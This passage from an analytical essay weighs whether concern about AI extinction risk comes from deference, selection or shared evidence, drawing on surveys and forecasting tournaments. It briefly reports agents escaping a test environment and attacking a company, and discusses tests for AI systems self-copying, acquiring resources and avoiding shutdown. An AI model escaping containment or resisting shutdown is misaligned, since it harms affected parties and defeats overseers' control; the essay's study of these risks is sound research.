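Members of the network have also worried about copying one another, especially in their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about whose views they relied on most. They named their own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, whom the organisers grouped with Open Philanthropy, at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Four other well-known members of the network followed. Respondents named surveys of AI researchers less often than one of the organisers had expected.

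Independent views may have been rarer than these answers suggest. An organiser acknowledged that people like to say they have their own view, even on an anonymous form. One reader, who could not remember exactly how they had answered, thought they might have claimed an independent view too eagerly. They said their view came largely from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs", and that the dates given by Cotra and another forecaster heavily affected even opinions they thought were their own.

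This is one of the few direct descriptions of influence through pressure from inside the network, and the person describing the pressure had not clearly noticed it at the time. It is one person's account, and the respondents were volunteers who may have been unusually interested in deference. But it fits a wider complaint. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* assumes that most people lack the time to form their own views on timelines, and asks them to name the person they are relying on instead of just giving a date. It suggests that discussions of p(doom) would probably benefit from this too.

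Someone who takes a 2040 timeline from Cotra could still decide for himself how dangerous AI would be, since timelines and risk estimates were only weakly related at the 2026 summit. A similar survey about p(doom) would be easy to run, and we would learn more from it than from the one on timelines.

Sceptics defer as well. Field cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun as believing the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero. A researcher who has never studied the arguments and says 1% because LeCun isn't worried is deferring just as much as a newcomer in Berkeley who says 30% because others there do. Few academics in Field's survey knew the basic terms, so many low estimates probably rest on a general impression of the field and of what respected colleagues think.

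### Telling argument from pressure

One way to separate social pressure from real changes in belief is to compare what people say in private with what they say in front of others. If members of an office put the risk at 15% on an anonymous form and at 25% in a meeting, pressure probably explains some of the difference. But a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggested that publishing people's answers under their names may favour lower estimates. A high estimate that is well received among peers in Berkeley could embarrass the same person in a newspaper.

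The summit's organisers could check this without identifying anyone, by comparing the average among the 59 attendees who let them publish their answers with the average among those who declined.

Anonymous answers would reveal only the pressure that people notice. They would miss someone who has absorbed other people's predicted dates and mistakes them for his own. It would help to ask each person for two estimates, one based only on reasons they can explain and one that also takes account of what others think. A member who answers 10% and then 25% is openly deferring to others for the extra 15 points, which may be sensible. If both answers are 25%, the next step would be to ask for the member's reasons.

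Those reasons can then be tested. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 30%, mainly because she expects human-level AI by 2030, before anyone knows how to control it. Two years later she expects it in 2045 and thinks the extra time would help a great deal. If her estimate is still 30% and she has no new reason for it, the expected date was probably not what convinced her. The same test works on a sceptic who says that language models will never be able to plan and later sees them plan.

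Researchers could also test whether arguments change people's estimates without contact with a group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. No friendships or jobs depended on agreeing with the model, so arguments can evidently change beliefs for some time without a group's influence. Similar dialogues about AI risk could replace the home reading in a lottery for course places.

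But people can respond to arguments and still end up wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that the same kind of persuasion works in the opposite direction. If arguments explained all of the network's influence on its members, that would mean the members weren't following the crowd, but the arguments could still be bad.

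Members can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that learning about any field changes people's views. Someone who trains as an earthquake engineer will come to worry more about old brick buildings, and nobody attributes that to her classmates' influence. Most of the practices that Ahmed and colleagues describe have counterparts in respectable sciences, which also have career advisers, prizes and papers written mainly for insiders. If the arguments are sound, we should expect estimates to rise after people join.

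But students of astrology presumably grow more confident in horoscopes too. The engineer's teachers have seen which buildings fell down, while nobody can yet check estimates of AI catastrophe against outcomes. The reply would be much stronger if people who learned the arguments thoroughly without joining the network ended up with similar estimates. So far, people who learned a little have changed their estimates only a little. Field's experts hardly moved after five minutes, and the least familiar listeners at Harvard moved 12 points after an hour. Long-standing members may have moved further because they studied the arguments for longer, or because they did so among friends who already believed them. It would help to survey lecturers who have taught the arguments for years in departments where nobody shares the worry, and there must by now be enough of them to do so.

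## Testing for shared evidence: whether members know something others do not

Members of the concerned network may give higher estimates of AI risk than outsiders because they know more. Some have studied the question for ten years or more, and others use new AI models months before the public can. If that knowledge explains their higher estimates, a sceptic who dismisses the network as an echo chamber is also dismissing evidence.

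If members know something others do not, outsiders who study the question should move towards the members' view, and the gap between the two groups should shrink when private evidence becomes public.

Suppose members and outsiders all start out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. Members then learn something that is 6.33 times as likely to be true if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. That multiplies their odds by 6.33, to about 1 to 3, or 25%. When outsiders learn the same thing, they should reach 25% too, closing the gap between the groups.

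If selection produced the gap, members were at 25% all along. Public evidence that doubled everyone's odds would raise members to 40% and outsiders from 5% to 9.5%. The gap would grow from 20 points to about 30, but members' odds would still be 6.33 times outsiders' odds. The ratio of the odds is therefore a better guide than the difference in points.

Evidence can also be public without outsiders reading it. Most of the researchers in Field's survey barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence, which had been in print for years. Shared evidence could still explain a gap in worry between members and outsiders that closes slowly, or only among people who do the reading.

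### Outsiders who study the question

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, machine learning researchers who had thought more about the question gave a median risk estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues use this difference only to argue that showing researchers more examples of rare risks probably wouldn't radically lower their estimates the way it did for college graduates.

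The difference is in the direction that shared evidence predicts, but it is modest. Going from 5% to 9% multiplies the odds by about 1.9, and getting from 5% to the safety summit's 25% would take about three increases of that size. So even if learning explained the whole difference, most of the gap would remain.

Researchers who have thought hard about the danger may not give higher estimates because of anything they learned, since a researcher who already finds the danger plausible has more reason to think about it. Very little selection of this kind would be enough to produce the difference, because people favour round numbers and medians can jump between them. On the direct extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and the median was 5%. If those people were just 1.13 times as likely as the rest to have thought hard about the subject, they would make up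 half of the group that had, and that group's median would be close to 10%.

Some of the respondents who had thought a lot about the question were also members of the network. Those whom Grace and colleagues thank by name include Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind. There are probably too few such people to move the median much, but the survey did not ask respondents where they had done their thinking, so a researcher who spent a year reading LessWrong and one who worked through the question alone both count as having thought a lot.

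Harvard undergraduates who had taken an AI class were likewise more likely to call extinction risk a global priority. The survey compared 98 of them with 175 other students, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in 200 surveys. Students who had taken an AI class also tended to expect AI to overtake humans sooner.

These students chose both to take the class and to answer a survey about AI. Computer science students were over-represented among the respondents. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team helped run the survey, and its members would be likely both to respond and to have taken such a class. A university that made an AI course compulsory could remove most of these problems by asking students for their estimates on the first and last days.

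The equivalent test for researchers would be to pay a random sample of them to spend two weeks reading the best papers for and against worrying about AI. The closest test so far used Field's five-minute texts, which changed hardly anyone's views.

### Experts who became worried late

Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's worry is harder to explain by selection. Both helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and were famous long before they publicly expressed alarm about human extinction. Neither needed the network's money or approval. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so.

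Bengio gave a similar account in a talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He said he and others had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that "it might be just in a few years". He worries most about systems that act instead of only answering questions.

Hinton and Bengio both point to progress that anyone in their field could see, as we would expect if shared evidence had changed their minds. But fast progress is mainly evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. To conclude that it might kill everyone, they also needed a reason to think people would fail to control it, and members of the network had been publishing such reasons for two decades. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, from shared evidence alone, or they may have been influenced in part by the older arguments, which they found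 more persuasive once powerful AI seemed close.

Hinton's number is also less independent than his change of mind. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. That week, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had already put the risk over the same period above 10%. Hinton was accepting a round figure already in circulation, so his 10% shouldn't count as a second independent estimate.

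Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He has followed the same progress at least as closely, and according to Field he considers the chance of catastrophe effectively zero. The public evidence evidently doesn't convince everyone who understands it. LeCun may be stubborn, or the other two may be too easily alarmed, but a difference in technical knowledge doesn't explain their disagreement.

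We also hear about converts because they make news. A professor who studied the arguments for six months and stayed at 2% would probably not be interviewed. To find out whether converts are more common than people who don't change their minds, someone could repeat Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI authors, whose average estimate was 8%. Most of them have presumably had reason to think about the subject since then.

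### Whether the gap shrinks as evidence becomes public

The AI Impacts surveys, which ask nearly the same questions each time, are the best record of how outsiders responded as AI systems visibly improved. The 2023 round covered more conferences than the one before, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the other researchers.

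| Survey | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the first two of these surveys. Researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. But their median estimate of the danger stayed the same. On a separate question about the effects of HLMI, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

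So the evidence that convinced researchers AI was coming sooner did not convince them it was more dangerous. This counts against the view that the network is worried mainly because it noticed the pace of progress early, because having less time to solve the safety problems should, if anything, make a catastrophe more likely. Researchers also did not become more convinced by one of the network's central arguments, that AI systems doing AI research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, their median answer was that this argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

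Researchers' estimates moved in the direction the shared-evidence explanation predicts, but by less than the latest median of 10% suggests. Across the three wordings of the extinction question, about 47% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more in 2023, and 51% did in December 2024. Because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, that four-point shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

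Researchers' views on policy also changed little. According to Portfolio, 72% wanted more AI safety research, up from 70% the year before, and 34% would have been most optimistic with slower AI progress, down from 35%. But support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

The response rate also fell, from 15% to 10%. If researchers with estimates of 10% or more had become 17% more likely to respond relative to everyone else, that alone would have raised their share from 47% to 51%. Opinion may therefore not have changed at all, although a small change seems more likely.

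Researchers' estimates were not converging either. Hanania gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so the middle half of the estimates spanned 24 percentage points, up from 19 in 2023. A quarter of respondents still put the risk at 1% or less after two years of improvement in language models.

Whether the gap has narrowed depends on which older survey of the network we use. In 2021 the network's median answer to one question was 30%, and in 2022 the researchers' median was 5%, so the network's odds were about eight times as high. The summit's 25% is only three times the researchers' latest 10% in odds, so by this comparison the gap has narrowed. But it has grown if we start from the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, whose median of 10% was only about twice the odds of the 5% in 2022.

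The figures also predate the evidence that would matter most. Researchers last answered in December 2024, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Members of the network can fairly argue that earlier systems gave evidence about how fast AI was advancing, and that evidence about its danger has only now become public.

A small survey from October 2026 gives a first impression of opinion since then. The outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Cybernews did not ask for the probability of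 extinction, and there is no earlier round to compare with.

If the next AI Impacts survey shows a much higher median, that would support the shared-evidence explanation but not prove it. Bestselling books, resignations and television interviews have made the network's arguments public along with the evidence. Outsiders might move towards 25% because they saw what the agents did, or because more of the people they respect were saying 25%. It would help to ask each respondent which events had changed their estimate, and to check whether those who could describe the events correctly had moved further.

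### People who see the systems first

Staff at the AI laboratories are the most likely to have private evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, so concern expressed publicly by staff goes well beyond a few people who resign. But signing doesn't show how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 60% might both sign, and a colleague who agrees with them might refuse because he fears for his job.

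The total also means little unless we know how many people could have signed. If the laboratories had 11,000 eligible staff, one in ten signed, and we would not know what the rest thought. Some people may have signed because a manager or friend had. The companies recruit many of their safety staff from the same fellowships and forums as the rest of the network, so some signatories were probably worried before they saw an unreleased model.

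A survey of estimates across a whole laboratory would be much more useful, but none seems to exist. The AI Impacts surveys are a poor substitute. Industry researchers gave the same median estimate as academics in 2023, which suggests that working at a company doesn't by itself make people worried. But the leading laboratories now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents, so the latest survey probably under-represents their staff.

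SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, covers a series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Nanda said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

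Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania reported on them. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks, so he at least stays partly because he is worried.

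Outside this series, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The 2026 paper also notes that Irving gave no time limit. The three estimates are for different questions, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole range from 10% to 70%. People with similar access to new systems seem to draw very different conclusions from them.

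Researchers close to the technology also disagree about what will happen next. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities were divided over whether AI that builds better AI would cause explosive growth in AI abilities.

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he also said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while at Anthropic the stakes were "well-understood", according to International Business Times.

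Both companies build some of the most capable AI systems, so their staff see much the same things. If early access were the main cause of worry, the two workforces should be about equally worried. The contrast Coxon describes fits better with differences in whom the companies hire and what their staff talk about. He is one witness, and he resigned in protest at both companies' conduct. But his remark about OpenAI is more believable because it weakens his own case.

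Outsiders can sometimes infer what a company's staff have seen from what the company does. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model was a fairly dramatic hint of private evidence, but forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* disagreed about when government restrictions would follow. Some took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and expected restrictions early. Others expected them later because they thought companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of state action.

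A laboratory could easily test for private evidence by asking all its staff for anonymous estimates of the risk before its next model is ready, after testers have used the model for a month, and again after its release. If the testers have seen something alarming, their estimates should rise first, and their colleagues' estimates should rise after the release, when they can use the model too. The testers' estimates might instead fall if they often see the model fail, which is also private evidence.

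## What happens when worried and sceptical forecasters argue

Forecasters make a useful comparison because their reputation doesn't depend on fearing AI or building it. Superforecasters earn that title by making unusually accurate short-range predictions in public tournaments, mostly about politics and economics. Tournaments also record people's estimates before and after they argue, which AI safety courses have rarely done. If worried people and sceptics disagree only because each side lacks the other's arguments or facts, months of paid discussion should bring their estimates closer together.

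### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The largest test of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), reports that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, climate or biology, and about 30 of them answered the AI questions as specialists.

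Over four stages, participants forecast alone at first and later in teams, where they compared estimates, wrote up the main arguments on each side and revised their own numbers. A recruitment notice offered $2,000 to $10,000 for taking part, depending on how much people contributed and how accurate they were.

Rewarding accurate forecasts of human extinction is difficult because no one would be alive to receive the reward. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) also noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that long-run outcomes lack good proxies. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best got the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes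 for well-argued explanations, so participants had financial reasons both to understand the other side and to persuade it.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
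| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. We can't compare either estimate directly with the 25% from the summit of safety leaders, because the summit's question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

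Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive explain only a small part of the difference. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When respondents assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times as high under that assumption.

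Four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the worried or the sceptical forecasters, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Someone who spends most of their time among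 worried people could easily make that mistake, although people in general tend to assume that others agree with them.

The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other participants' estimates, but only because they were better at predicting each other's. Both groups did about equally well at predicting the experts' estimates. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have predicted each other better because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

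Some participants thought the debate was too limited to be a real test. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that the organisers had spread it over 59 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at his reasons for disagreeing. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Another participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

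### Members of the network among the experts

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader who cites the institute's full report. That is roughly 34 experts and 8 superforecasters. The two groups therefore differ in their ties to the network of people worried about AI, as well as in their specialist knowledge.

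Going to a meetup is a weak tie. The 42% also covers experts in every field, so the share among AI specialists could be higher or lower. If it was about the same, 12 of the 29 specialists who answered the extinction question had been to a meetup. In the most extreme case, where all 12 gave estimates above the experts' median of 3%, the median for the other 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the 29 answers instead of the fifteenth, and could be well below 3%. If attendance was unrelated to the estimates, leaving out the 12 would change little. Separate medians for experts with and without such ties would show which case is closer to the truth.

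People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. This could be because some people are by temperament more inclined to expect disaster, and the network attracts them. But effective altruists read and talk about all of these dangers, so spending time with them could equally have raised all three estimates.

Participants with no ties to the network also saw its estimates. Another reader counted seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk, mostly from sources close to effective altruism, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that many others had treated the 10% in the same material as the extreme position and didn't want to go above it. The experts' 3% may therefore partly reflect what members of the network had already written. However, the superforecasters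 had the same material and gave much lower estimates.

### Eight weeks with a chosen opponent

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in a report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

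The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, written good explanations and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 worried participants were recruited largely through the network. The organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, then looked more widely for safety researchers and for generalists at places such as Rethink Priorities. They expected everyone in this group to put the risk above 10%.

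The sceptics did most of the preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

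Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

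The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group's odds were still about 208 times the sceptics' at the end, down from about 333 times at the start.

Even this movement may have had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. Another shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that people might survive, and one gave no reason. Only one cited a better understanding of a fact relevant to the argument, which was how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

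At the Harvard event, the listeners who knew least about the arguments raised their estimates by 12 points after about an hour. The sceptics read and argued for 80 hours and hardly changed theirs. Part of the difference is probably due to how participants were selected. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about a book on extinction. The sceptics had still put the risk below 1% in a tournament that paid others to persuade them, so anyone the worried side had won over by then would not have qualified. We therefore can't infer from the collaboration how an ordinary sceptic would respond to 80 hours of the same material.

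### What they disagreed about

The organisers and participants suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

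That figure averages over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each was. It is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that the finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worried participants would become less worried if years of further progress went by without one.

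Sceptics generally said that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is at least close to what they had in mind. Asking the same 11 people for new estimates would take them a few minutes and would show whether such evidence does persuade them.

Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups expected AI to surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of bad outcomes from AI, including severe falls in population or well-being,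 and the worried group gave 40%. The two groups were closer on this than the sceptics' 0.12% estimate of the risk would suggest.

The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans reached their continents, and they put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. Their way of reasoning resembles a readiness to accept strange conclusions. If people had that trait before they joined the network, that would support selection. But people could also learn to trust long arguments through years of discussion on LessWrong, and the collaboration had no record of how its participants used to think.

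### Forecasters with ties to the network

Some good forecasters are worried about AI. Several of the worried participants in the collaboration had strong public records on short-range questions. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters with ties to effective altruism, has also given much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters.

Those ties may not explain the whole difference. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had also spent longer thinking about AI and knew more about the technology. The team is much smaller than the tournament's group of superforecasters and had different incentives. The two groups also answered different questions, although the commenter expected them to disagree considerably even on an identical one. Samotsvety's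 example shows that a talent for forecasting doesn't by itself make people sceptical, but we can't tell from it whether its members' friends, their extra study or their temperament made them more worried.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, according to Hadshar. That is between the 0.38% estimated by the tournament's superforecasters and the 3% estimated by its AI experts. Astral Codex Ten suspects that the site is especially popular with rationalists who worry about such risks.

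Metaculus users also seem to have reacted more strongly to the news than the tournament's participants did. According to Astral Codex Ten, their forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI more than doubled in the year after the summer of 2022, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, they mostly kept their old estimates, though they had seen the same public events. However, the mix of users on a website changes all the time, so worried newcomers could have raised the Metaculus forecast without any existing users changing their minds.

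### What the stalemate implies

The two studies count against the idea that a good argument is enough to make people worried, at least when they already have a settled view, and against a simple version of the shared-evidence explanation. If the worried side's estimates had rested on facts it could share, 80 hours should have been enough to share the main ones. Members may have learned more since 2023, and staff at AI companies may know things they aren't allowed to tell, but neither possibility could explain why the gap was already so wide.

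Newcomers may be much easier to influence than the sceptics, who had defended low estimates in writing before the collaboration began. A first-year student who joins a reading group may never have made an estimate. Most participants in Field's experiment with short texts also had an opinion already, so it doesn't show how newcomers respond either.

Video calls with an opponent also don't resemble life in the network. None of the participants moved into a shared house, took a job that depended on their opponents' approval or had lunch with them every day. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. He may be right about discussion, but a year of full-time work in an AI safety office is about 2,000 hours, 25 times what the median sceptic spent, and it comes with colleagues and friends.

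One finding from the collaboration suggests that peers may influence forecasters' views. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something new, though they acknowledge that it could be deference. Either way, if everyone in a group waits for trusted peers to change their minds first, the group could keep its estimate even if many members privately doubt it.

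The stalemate could also have arisen because each side ignored good evidence from the other. People who considered their opponents as reliable as themselves should have ended up much closer together, so most participants must have trusted their own side's judgement more. They may have had good reasons, but at most one group can have been right to do so.

Deference can also make a worried person less worried. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after seeing the tournament's results, which was as far as he could make himself go. The sceptics' arguments did not impress him, and he moved only because of who the sceptics were.

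### Who has been more accurate since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

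| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly did better, but the four results show less than four independent ones would, because they all depended on how quickly language models would improve. Anyone who was right about that would probably have done well on all four.

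Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experts did worse on climate technology, where they were too optimistic. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more.

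In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to be the field moving fastest.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. This partly supports the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly. But the institute notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and AI progress was a clear exception.

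The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives us little reason to trust either the worried or the sceptical forecasters more about extinction.

A perfect record of forecasting AI progress would not settle who is right about extinction, because progress mainly affects the chance that advanced AI arrives, and the two sides disagree far more about what happens after that. The sceptics in the collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain it would arrive by then and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

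The early arrival of AGI might matter more, but even when the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction was half the estimate experts gave without assuming anything about AGI. A superforecaster can therefore admit being badly wrong about the mathematics olympiad and still reasonably consider extinction very unlikely.

Astral Codex Ten points out that if humanity is still here in 2100, that will be weak evidence about which group was right. A 0.38% chance of extinction from AI implies a 99.6% chance of avoiding it, and a 3% chance implies 97%, so someone holding either forecast would have expected humanity to survive.

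Some of the tournament's remaining questions are due to be answered in 2030, but one of the most prominent is again about the arrival of AGI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. Questions about whether AI systems evade control, and whether people manage to stop them, would be more relevant to the dispute. The institute could put them to its expert panel, which started in November 2025 with 339 members and gets new questions roughly every month.

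## What the cause implies for whether the estimates are right

Neither side's forecasting record settles who is right about extinction, so critics often focus on where the estimates came from. They argue that if someone expects an AI catastrophe because of the people they spend time with, everyone else can discount that person's estimate.

A standard example of this reasoning comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction,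 and he was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when people in his position should change their minds.

### The argument from contingency

Applied to AI, Cohen's worry becomes a short argument:

1. If you had settled somewhere else, you would give a different estimate of the risk.
2. Where you settled has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
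3. So you should trust your estimate less.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what caused the estimate. A researcher might have arrived in Berkeley at 5%, now say 25%, and still say 5% if he had moved to Munich instead. Influence caused his estimate, so the premise is true of him. A colleague who already said 25% before she met anyone working on the subject would say the same in Munich, so the premise is false of her and the argument fails. Max is probably closer to the colleague, because he cared about the subject before he knew that anyone worked on it.

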